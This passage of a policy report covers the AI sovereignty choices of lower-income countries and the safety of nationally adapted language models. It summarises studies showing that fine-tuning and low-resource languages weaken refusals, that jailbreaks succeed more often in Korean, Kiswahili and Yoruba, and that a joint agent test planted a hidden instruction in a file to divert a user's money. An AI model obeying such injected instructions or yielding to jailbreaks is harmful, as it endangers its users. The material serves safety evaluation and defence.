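ICTworks favours using foreign frontier models while building a local fallback. The first step is to decide which services could manage with a weaker model. Stanford FSI considers this distinction critical and finds that governments have often not made it. For a health ministry, the exercise might go as follows:

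- Summaries of clinic notes could move to an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines, with some loss of quality.
- Warnings about dangerous drug combinations could fall back on an ordinary database, which needs no language model.
- Scans of the ministry's software for security flaws may need a frontier model, because attackers could be using one.

The ministry would then have to keep its instructions and test questions in a form that works with any model, and practise switching models a few times a year. If the fallback is nearly as good, the ministry may not need the frontier model at all. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar argument about Europe from Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, who questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race and recommended smaller, more efficient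 models. Her argument is stronger for countries with less to spend.

### Buying together

Suppliers can easily ignore one small state's request for better terms, so small states might gain bargaining power by buying as a large group. Stanford FSI discusses a "third stack", an alternative to the American and Chinese systems that middle powers would build from open models and varied hardware. It would be viable only if its members agreed on standards for buying and using AI, so that they could pool their purchasing power.

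Middle powers might overlook poorer states when they choose partners. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the shutdown by proposing that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate as a bloc through the African Union or a regional body, and regards the African Continental Free Trade Area as the best existing framework for doing so. She estimates that shared African computing could take five to ten years to build, so negotiation is the only response that could affect current decisions about access.

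Her case for speed is sound, but a bloc is hard to hold together. If twenty governments agreed to buy only from suppliers that promise 90 days' notice before a cut-off, the United States could offer one of them early access to a new model for signing alone. That government would gain at once, while the other nineteen would lose some bargaining power and each have more reason to take the next offer. Stanford FSI expects Washington to have an incentive to make such bilateral deals if it sees the third stack as a threat. Washington has already negotiated its health-data agreements with African countries one by one.

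Shared contract terms would be a more realistic start than a shared AI stack. Governments could agree on a standard clause covering notice, the return of data and access to an older model during a dispute, and still choose what to buy. Each would lose little by joining, so it would have less reason to break the agreement. Suppliers might also accept a standard clause for twenty countries more readily than negotiate a separate one with each.

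### Leverage and why it may work only once

Some states have something that AI companies or their governments need. Stanford FSI lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, a market too important to lose, and valuable local data. The US already includes minerals in its AI diplomacy through Pax Silica, the supply-chain alliance it leads. But membership doesn't guarantee access to models. Several European governments joined in June while the US was restricting their use of frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

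Stanford FSI warns that a state may be able to threaten or use its leverage only once before providers diversify. Suppose a country stops exporting a mineral until its ministries regain access to a model. Chip makers face higher costs, and the country may get what it wants. But the buyers will also look for other mines, build up stocks and try substitutes, so the same threat will be much less effective five years later.

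How quickly a state loses its bargaining power depends on what it is withholding. Language data loses its bargaining value almost immediately after delivery, because a developer with 10,000 hours of Hausa speech can keep training on it. The owner has to settle the terms beforehand or keep producing new recordings. Cheap electricity gives longer-lasting leverage, since a company can't easily move a data centre after building it, though a government that exploits this may struggle to attract another. A state can use market access as leverage repeatedly if its market keeps growing, which is an option for India but not for Togo on its own.

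The same logic applies to the United States. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Kerry saw a similar reaction when he was running the Commerce Department in 2013, as foreign customers began to look for alternatives after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. The US government later published more about its surveillance and added safeguards, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States.

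American leverage over AI may last longer than Kerry's example suggests, especially if the best models pull further ahead of open ones. European customers in 2013 could move their files to a European server, but few countries can replace a frontier model.

### Assured access in exchange for safety commitments

Assured access is a promise by a supplier state or company that it will not cut a country off. Stanford FSI suggests that the United States could offer it in return for safety and security commitments. The memo leaves the terms open, but a workable bargain might include these:

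| Promise | Who makes it | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons before any cut-off | US government and company | Only when a dispute arises; compensation could be agreed in advance |
| An older model stays available during a dispute | US government and company | Regular trial runs of the switch |
| Defensive tools for banks and public services | Company, with US approval | The named organisations can log in and use them |
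| Secure accounts and no resale to attackers | Receiving state | Audits and the company's usage records |
| Reports of misuse and serious failures | Receiving state | Partly; a lack of reports may mean a lack of problems or of reporting |
| Safety tests before use in public services | Receiving state | Shared results and repeat tests by outsiders |

Parts of this bargain already exist between companies. Glasswing partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access. Extending the idea to governments would make inspection a problem, because a company that checks usage records can learn what a foreign ministry is working on. An independent auditor could confirm that the accounts are secure without passing on their contents.

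American promises are harder to verify. A developer can monitor how its customers use a model, but a customer can't see a classified threshold or the discussions that precede an export order. The customer learns whether the United States will keep a promise only when it has a reason to break it. Stanford FSI reports that many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner and that, without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage. American policy has also changed quickly. According to Kerry, the administration went within weeks from firmly opposing AI regulation to reviewing new models voluntarily, and then to effectively shutting down the most advanced ones. A promise in a statute or treaty would be harder to reverse than one in a minister's letter.

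A deeper problem is that guaranteed access conflicts with safety. Access is most secure when customers have a copy of the model on their own machines, but then nobody could recall it if a serious flaw emerged. If the supplier can recall the model, the customer can still be cut off. An agreement could narrow this conflict by guaranteeing a level of service instead of a particular model. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout. An agreement could similarly allow the newest model to be suspended quickly while protecting access to the previous one, which would be enough for most hospitals and tax offices.

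The parties would also need to agree on when a flaw justifies suspension. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards by how much the method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would make arbitrary suspensions easier to spot. But the companies drafting it are mostly suppliers, and importing countries would have more reason to trust it if they helped set the threshold.

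Many of these governments give catastrophic risks a low priority, so commitments on cybersecurity may be a better place to begin. Better cybersecurity is clearly in both sides' interest, since it helps protect a finance ministry's payment system and an American company's accounts.

Stanford FSI thinks bargaining for access to frontier models is most viable for countries such as India, which can offer data, or Brazil, which can offer energy, and sees no clear leverage for the rest. Philanthropic organisations are arranging agreements between American developers and some poorer countries for particular uses, but it is uncertain whether these can lead to broader agreements. A charity can pay for a clinic's access to a model, but it cannot stop a government from restricting exports.

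The United States has some reason to pay attention to these states. Its government wants the world to adopt American AI, so every country that chooses a Chinese model instead is a small setback. More importantly, rich countries would benefit from better defences in poor ones. The IMF points out that banks around the world share software, cloud services and payment networks, so an attack that starts in a weakly defended country may spread to others.

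This is a reason to provide defensive tools without asking for minerals or data in return. A supplier could begin with a regional cybersecurity team that checks code for several governments, since one team's accounts would be easier to secure than those of a dozen ministries. The team could then check the Malawian tax office's software even if Malawi had nothing to offer in exchange.

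## Whether national AI systems are safe

A ministry that moves from an American service to a model on its own machines becomes responsible for the model's safeguards. The developer of a commercial chatbot usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate filters (guardrail models) that check questions and answers, and watches for accounts that misuse the service. A downloaded model comes with only the refusals it learned in training, so the ministry has to add filters and monitoring itself.

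When a national model fails, it mostly harms its own users, for example by giving a patient dangerous advice. A national model adds to other countries' risks if it helps attackers do something they couldn't do with the models they already have, or if developers abroad build on it. It can reduce shared risk if it handles a local language more safely than the foreign model people would otherwise use.

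### Who controls the safeguards

A small domestically trained model, such as South Africa's InkubaLM, has only the safeguards its developer builds. Once the weights are public, anyone can change those safeguards in their own copy. Few people abroad would notice a failure, because few use the model. But a model this basic would hardly help anyone plan a serious attack.

The original developer of an open-weight model decides what it refuses at first. A local developer who adapts the model then changes its behaviour, sometimes unintentionally. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that each model family's refusal behaviour stays fairly stable across generations and sizes. Some families refuse many harmless questions, while others answer more harmful ones. A government that adapts a model will probably inherit these tendencies. The local developer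 is the most likely to notice a failure, provided it keeps testing after release.

If a foreign supplier runs a capable closed model on national hardware, it keeps control of the safeguards and may spot misuse, depending on the contract. If a ministry instead downloads a strong open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 and runs it on that hardware, the ministry's engineers can change the safeguards, and probably nobody outside the ministry would see a failure. Such a model is far more useful to attackers than InkubaLM, but they could download it whether or not the ministry did. The added risk is that intruders could use the ministry's cluster of chips to run it.

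Many of these countries have few people who can test AI systems for failures. For *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias interviewed 20 people who work on testing and auditing AI in Asia, Latin America and Africa. She describes shortages of skills, computing power and money, and weak commercial incentives to test. Testers also have to adapt tests made in rich countries. One widely used bias test covers race, religion and disability but not caste, so Indian researchers had to rewrite its questions, translate them into seven languages and devise new scores before they could use it.

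### How further training changes safeguards

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) recounts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, on two sets of about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers. They repeated each run five times with different random starting settings and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. With both datasets, both models complied with substantially more harmful requests after fine-tuning than before.

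The size of the effect varied partly by chance. After four rounds of training on the same data, one version of Meta's model complied with 73 percent of the requests and another with 82 percent. So a ministry that tests one version once could easily misjudge whether a change had made its model safer.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Meta's model on its own answers, and its safeguards weakened much less. This suggests that new content weakens safeguards more than the training process itself does, which is a concern for national models because they are built to learn new content. But the experiment used English text and small models, so it can't show how much training in Hausa or Thai would weaken safeguards.

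*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested sovereign models with ten harmful requests, each disguised in 75 ways. Meta's Llama 3 8B complied 15.6 percent of the time. Two models adapted from it, Typhoon for Thai and a Swedish-built model for Nordic languages, complied roughly two to three times as often.

Local adaptation did make Typhoon more fluent in Thai. Native speakers rated its answers 3 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 1 for the original Llama, although it did no better on Thai exam questions. Chae and colleagues used only one family of attacks and ten underlying requests, and they acknowledge that their sample underrepresents the Global South. Their study is good evidence that local adaptation can weaken safeguards, but not that it always does.

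*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 500 plainly worded prompts in formal Indonesian, and again in colloquial Indonesian and several regional languages where the models supported them. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on Google's Gemma 2 model family. In formal Indonesian, 13.6 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 4.4 percent for Google's own chat version of Gemma 2. In Sundanese, Sahabat-AI's rate was 34.8 percent.

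The comparison with Gemma doesn't prove that Indonesian training removed Google's safeguards. Developers often release both a raw model and a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests. A team that starts from the raw model has to do the safety training itself, and a poor result may mean it did too little. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes building its smaller model from a raw Nvidia model, with separate rounds of language training and instruction training.

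A team may also miss the damage if it checks only whether the model has become more useful. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image-generating models, found that quality often held steady or improved after harmless fine-tuning, even as harmful behaviour returned. A language-model team that asks native speakers only about fluency could miss the same problem.

The damage is often repairable. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the damage as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help models keep old skills while learning new ones. Azmi and colleagues tried a simpler repair on Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model that had given the most unsafe answers in their tests. They fine-tuned it on 2,014 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian.

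| Language | Unsafe answers before, out of 500 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 |
| Javanese | 196 | 45 |
| Sundanese | 178 | 45 |

Sailor2's scores on six general Indonesian tests barely changed, and the improvement carried over to languages that were not in the new training data. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the gains would probably be smaller on unfamiliar requests. The study also did not check whether the repaired model had begun to refuse harmless questions.

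The definition of "unsafe" here is also partly political. About a quarter of the test prompts concern Indonesian sensitivities, including religious insults and supernatural claims. Under the standard, a model should also refuse to advocate regional separatism. A government could use the same technique to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon or from discussing independence for Papua, and a single safety score would not distinguish between the two uses.

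### Safety in less-resourced languages

Foreign models also have safety problems in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in ten of these languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, with about 2,000 prompts per language. Half the prompts are harmful, and half are harmless questions about the same situations, such as a local election dispute. An AI judge scored how well selected models handled the risks in 2,500 prompts each.

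| Model | Safety score in African languages, out of 100 | Safety score in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, adapted to African languages | 55.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The gap between the two languages is small for the two commercial models and large for the three open-weight models, the kind that governments adapt. The judge was another OpenAI model and may have scored GPT-5.6 Luna too generously, but that bias would less easily explain each model's gap, since the same judge scored both languages.

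Many of the low scores came from the models' poor language skills. A model may answer a harmful Wolof request in sentences too broken to be useful, and a simple test might count that as a refusal. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it makes models look safer than they are. If the developer then improves the model's Wolof without improving its safeguards, the model may start giving usable answers to harmful requests.

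Human raters found the same problem in Nigeria. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 openly harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 answers per model in each language. GPT-4o Mini refused 47 percent of the English prompts and 1 percent of the Yoruba ones, and its share of harmful answers rose from 18 percent in English to 41 percent in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B refused no Yoruba prompts, yet its share of harmful answers fell from 34 to 11 percent because it seemed to understand only 8 percent of the prompts.

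Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92 percent of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers to 6 percent, so a model can be both competent and fairly safe in the language. All six models are old, and the results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that the best commercial systems have since improved. Older and smaller models still matter because they are cheap to run and many national projects start from them.

It is less clear why models fail to refuse harmful requests that they do understand. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared models' internal activity with their answers. When a model answered a harmful request, its internal activity often still contained signs that the request was harmful. Similarly, Azime and colleagues found that AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was the best open-weight model at labelling prompts as safe or unsafe, with a score of 90.6 percent,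 but was much worse at responding to them safely. If this pattern is common, a local developer may only need to train a model to refuse the Yoruba requests it can already identify as harmful.

Evidence for Kazakh is weaker. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,717 prompts that native speakers wrote in the style of children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused 28.2 percent of a sample of 1,001. This rate is weak evidence about safety because the collection includes questions a model should answer, such as whether it is normal to feel dizzy on standing up. The study also didn't test Kazakhstan's own model. The prompts could still be valuable to that model's developers if native speakers rated the answers.

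### What developers publish about safety

An outsider who wants to check a national model needs to know where it came from, how its developer tested it and whom to contact about a fault. Responsibility is documented most clearly for Nigeria's model. Its model card, Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, names the ministry that oversees the model, the company that maintains it and a place to raise problems. Reviewers scored the model's Hausa answers 1.11 out of 5 for bias and fairness, but the card doesn't explain the scale. The card lists "some bias issues" as a limitation, and lists training from human feedback, a common way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, as future work.

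*Sunflower* (2025) describes Ugandan models that volunteers tested in person in several local languages, and reports that false answers remain a problem. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) identifies Latam-GPT's base as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on 300 billion tokens. In the table, "not found" means no public information turned up, so a developer may have run tests without publishing them.

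| Model | Base model | Published safety tests | Languages in those tests | Responsible body | Way to report faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS, Nigeria | Llama 3 8B | Human ratings of bias; tests with harmful requests not found | English, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba | Communications ministry, with NCAIR; Awarri Technologies maintains it | Online discussion page or the company |
| Sunflower, Uganda | Qwen3.5 27B in a 2026 version | By outsiders: recognising types of harm (Azime and colleagues) | Ten African languages, English | Sunbird AI | Not found |
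| SEA-LION v4.8, Singapore | Nvidia Nemotron 3 | SEA-SafeguardBench | Seven Southeast Asian languages | AI Singapore | General email address |
| Sahabat-AI, Indonesia | Gemma 2 9B | By outsiders: harmful prompts (Azmi and colleagues) | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese | GoTo, the publisher | Not found |
| Latam-GPT, Latin America | Llama 3.1 70B | Not found | Not found | Chile's national AI centre | Not found |

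SEA-LION has the strongest safety testing record. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) contains prompts that native speakers wrote or checked, so it can catch problems that a translated English test would miss. For two of the other models, the only tests with harmful prompts came from university researchers and their partners, who have no duty to repeat them when a new version is released.

Nigeria's licence shows how little a developer can enforce once a model is public. It bans surveillance and disinformation, and requires a separate agreement for any service with more than 1,000 active users. The government can revoke a user's rights, but it can't delete the model from the user's computer. The user limit may still help, since a clinic chain or bank that wants to serve more people than that has to talk to the company first.

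### The case that many developers means weaker safeguards

Anyone who wants a harmful answer needs only one model that will give it. If fifty countries each adapt and release a model, a few careless releases could undo some of the others' precautions. Chae and colleagues suspect that sovereign projects emphasize cultural fit so much that they neglect safety, and say some have failed to meet even basic standards.

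Most national models fall well short of the computing thresholds in EU and Californian law and are too far below the frontier for this to matter much to other countries. An attacker who wants help with a computer virus has no reason to choose a weakened 8-billion-parameter Hausa model when stronger open-weight models are free to download. This argument is very strong for small models trained domestically and fairly strong for today's adapted models. It fails for a near-frontier model on national hardware, and it will get weaker for adapted models as the base models improve.

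Fraud is an exception, because a scammer needs fluent language more than technical skill. Dias lists AI-assisted scams by criminal groups among the most common AI risks in Southeast Asia. A model that writes convincing Khmer helps Cambodian schools, but it also helps scammers write fake bank messages. The harm can spread to other countries where the language is spoken, and a local developer that improves a model's fluency ought to test whether it can be used for scams.

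Local developers are also well placed to fix failures that foreign companies miss. Imported filters often do badly in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of those they tested scored 53 percent or less at separating safe from unsafe prompts, with some missing harm and others flagging harmless questions. The researchers trained their own filter of only 270 million parameters, which performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. *SEA-Guard* (2026) takes a similar approach for Southeast Asia.

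This argument applies best to adapted models and to foreign models that a ministry runs itself, since either can run behind a local filter. So far it is mostly about what local developers could do. AfriqueQwen and Sahabat-AI were less safe in local languages than the best foreign models in the same tests. Sailor2 shows how much a developer can gain from about 2,000 examples, which cost little compared with training a model.

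A third reply is that large suppliers pose the larger risk. OpenAI, Google and their rivals have the most capable models and the most users, so a mistake by one of them can affect many countries at once. This argument is most convincing for capable foreign models, wherever they are hosted. In everyday use, though, these companies' models can be safer than local ones, as the African results for GPT-5.6 Luna show. A health ministry might reasonably choose a foreign model because it is safer for patients, even while its government worries about what the same company will release next.

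### Data centres and loose rules

Governments might also offer weak rules to attract data centres. This concern applies mainly to states that could host very large ones, such as those in the Gulf. Stargate UAE, a planned campus whose backers include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, would draw as much as 5 gigawatts. Syed and colleagues compare that to Kenya's entire generating capacity. They also find that the AI strategies of Bangladesh, the Emirates and most African Union members contain much about data and buying chips but little or nothing about water, the grid or emissions.

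These omissions suggest that governments are trying to attract data centres before they have settled the local costs, but this is not evidence that any state has offered looser rules on dangerous models. Such an offer would also have limited value to a company, because the EU's AI Act covers models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained, and American export controls can apply to American technology abroad.

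A host country with loose rules would be most useful to a developer that doesn't need those markets or that keeps a powerful model for its own use. Foreign regulators might not learn of such a model until something went wrong. A host government could reduce that risk by requiring large customers to identify themselves and report major training runs before it connects them to the grid. Kenya or Kazakhstan could write that requirement into a data centre contract even if it couldn't test a frontier model itself.

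## Sharing model evaluations

Few governments can test a frontier model alone, so a lower-income state usually does one part of a joint evaluation by several countries. Suppose Kenya wants to know whether a model would help criminals write scam messages in Kiswahili. Officials first decide what counts as a failure. They write test prompts or translate existing ones, arrange access to the model, run the prompts and score the answers. Everyone involved then has to agree on what to publish.

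| Step | What a small team can do | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Ask banks, clinics and police which failures they see | Richer partners lead most joint tests and pick the topics |
| Writing and translating tests | Write realistic prompts; correct machine translations | Few fluent speakers also know how to test AI |
| Getting access | Download open-weight models; pay for commercial ones | Unreleased models |
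| Running and scoring | Test small models on a laptop; rate answers by hand | Chips for large models; enough reviewers to check each other |
| Publishing | Release scores and harmless examples | Results that would help attackers or anger a supplier |

Small tests take little time or money. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 100 harmful requests in English, Kiswahili and four other languages. Free software translated the requests and labelled the answers, and the test took about two hours on a consumer computer.

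Stanford University's HELM project was far larger, with 30 models and 42 scenarios. According to Dias, it spent $38,001 on fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 chip-hours for open ones. If each chip-hour cost $3, the total would be about $97,000, or $3,200 per model. A ministry could afford that for the two or three models it might buy. But many of the testers Dias interviewed are academics or work for charities, and they often can't use a chip cluster even if their country has one. Data transfer limits can add to the cost. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use expensive methods that keep personal data on local devices.

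Even if a commercial model is public and a government can pay to use it, the government needs the company's cooperation to test it thoroughly. A tester who sends a chatbot hundreds of requests for scam messages looks just like a scammer, and the company may close the account.

### The evaluation network

The main forum for shared testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported that Kenya was a founding member and the only African one. Dias notes that Kenya is also the only developing country in the network, although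 India and China have their own safety institutes or agencies.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test before that meeting. It was a pilot on a single model, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a proof of concept.

In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. It has since concentrated on the science of measurement, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026. The American member, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also has political aims. It seeks to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,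 and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Those aims could become awkward for Kenya, which belongs to both the network and the Shanghai-based WAICO.

In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agree on: evaluators should set a clear objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, estimate the uncertainty in their results and consider different languages and cultures. Later that year, at a meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guidance document, written mainly for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this guidance and three papers by individual members.

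The guidance on comparability covers how evaluators generate a model's answers and how they score them. Small differences in either can change a result. For example, a model may open with a warning and then explain how to commit a crime anyway. If evaluators in Nairobi allow answers of 1,000 words and evaluators in Ottawa cut them off at 100, the Ottawa evaluators may see only the warning and record the answer as safe.

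The paper by Canada's institute on what evaluators should share recommends as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods. However, it recommends withholding material that could help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Withholding questions also stops developers from training their models on them, which would make later scores meaningless.

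France's paper, on evaluating models when money, time and staff are short, is the most useful for a country like Kenya. It recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Kenya's health ministry might be deciding whether to let a model answer patients in Kiswahili. Fifty real questions from clinics could be enough to reject the model if ten of the answers were dangerous. A thousand questions about biological weapons would cost far more and probably wouldn't affect the decision.

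### Two models in ten languages

Singapore led the network's second joint exercise, which tested whether safeguards work across languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave an early account, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports the full results. The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

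Of the 699 prompts in the full English test set, 251 were jailbreak attempts, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models didn't refuse everything. The members used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages got only part of the set.

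Singapore ran the prompts in every language. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. Reviewers at the participating institutes checked these verdicts in the languages they knew, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the model.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 percent. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

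For Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories, but Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which, so a Kenyan ministry can't use the result to choose between them. Both models are free to download and the prompts are public, so Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili test to find out. Newer versions of Gemma have replaced the one tested, but the result still matters to countries that built on the older version, as Indonesia did with Sahabat-AI.

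Kenya's institute wrote the Kiswahili chapter, which gives examples rather than scores. One model said it wouldn't reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Another answer gave some of the steps for an illegal act before explaining that it was illegal. When a user asked what to do about a hacked online tax account, the model explained how to view past transactions. The models often mixed English into their answers or replied entirely in English, and they made up more information in Kiswahili than in English.

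Native speakers also caught mistakes by the AI judge, which failed to count an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. The best figures on such errors come from Japan's chapter. Its reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from one model, and the judge flagged 41 of them. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30. A country that relied on the judge alone would have put the first model's failure rate at about 10 percent instead of 20.

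Translation also caused problems. Canada's team reviewed the Cantonese answers as if the user were an immigrant from Hong Kong living in Canada. One prompt, about copying a poem by T. S. Eliot, no longer tested anything because the poem's copyright has expired in Canada and copying it is legal. A Kenyan team could easily make the same mistake by translating an American question about tax evasion word for word.

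### How much a small test can show

On one set of 48 prompts, the AI judge rated 91.7 percent of a model's Japanese answers acceptable and 89.6 percent of its English ones. That is 44 answers against 43, a difference of one. If p is the share of acceptable answers and n is the number of prompts in each language, the usual margin of error for the difference between two languages is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

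With 48 prompts per language and a safe-response rate of 90%, the margin of error on the difference between two languages is 12 percentage points. Japanese responses could be anywhere from 10 points less safe than English ones to 14 points safer. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 prompts per language. Vij and colleagues warn that firmer conclusions would need a larger set of prompts.

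Comparing Korean and English prompt by prompt is more efficient because the same prompts were used in both. South Korea's reviewers found 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in only one language because the answers really differed. It worked only in Korean in 98 of these and only in English in 29. If language made no difference, the split would be roughly even. Some prompts may be counted twice, once for each model, but that can't explain such a large imbalance.

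The laptop test of Llama 3.1 8B falls in between. Excluding copyright questions, the test found no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, eight to the same requests in Kiswahili and five in Tagalog. Chance alone would produce a gap from English as large as Kiswahili's less than 1 percent of the time, and one as large as Tagalog's about 6 percent of the time. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* relied on one small filter model to label every answer, and such filters often make mistakes in African languages. Having a Kiswahili speaker check the answers for an hour would probably improve the Kiswahili result more than adding a hundred prompts.

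### Kenya's part in testing AI agents

The network's third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cyberattacks, led by Britain. Some tasks in the first part were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file the agent had to read that included a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

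The members took most of these tasks from public test sets. Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. Most of the other tests in both exercises came from research groups in richer countries, so the fraud tasks are the clearest case of Kenya influencing what the network measures.

| | Chat exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
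| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Tests per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average share acceptable or passed | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| How often AI judges disagreed with people | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

The agents' low scores partly reflect incompetence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools, and in English about 30 percent of harmless tasks failed in execution. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages, and they note that with 156 tasks, a 2 percent difference between languages amounts to about three tasks.

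In the agent exercise, Kiswahili was one of the three languages in which the AI judges disagreed most with human reviewers, although it had been among the four with the least disagreement in the chat exercise. The two exercises used different tasks, models and review procedures. Reviewers in the chat exercise could see the AI judge's verdict while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. For the agent exercise, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main scoring sheet.

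*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises the Kiswahili agent tests as serious work that native speakers reviewed, but warns against assuming that they settle whether models are safe in Kiswahili. The tests cover fraud and leaks, but not whether a chatbot will explain how to hurt someone. The earlier exercise did cover violent crime and jailbreaks in Kiswahili, though only on two models that are now old.

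Kenya's institute can therefore write tests, translate them, rate answers and analyse the results. Neither report shows that it ran the models itself. Singapore ran them for Kiswahili both times, and Australia, Japan, France and South Korea also ran their own tests. Judging by the order of names in the contributor lists, the same four people did Kenya's work in both exercises. Published figures for the institute's staff and budget are hard to find.

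The legal status of Kenya's institute is also unclear. *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* (Ogada, 2026) reports that a Kenya AI Safety Institute "will also be created" under a draft AI policy the government published in July 2026. It would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before wide use. The institute that appears in the network's reports is probably a small team without those powers. The draft should lead to an AI Governance Act, which could give the institute a budget and the right to see the systems that ministries buy.

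### The Global South Network and the New Delhi commitments

Most lower-income countries have no such team. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said in February 2026 that many were unlikely to have a safety institute in the near term, and that civil society groups could do some of the work. She was launching the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, with partners that include the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records five projects for its first year:

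- tests of how well models work in many languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to women and other groups because of their gender, for use in a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, which it will try out on effects on jobs
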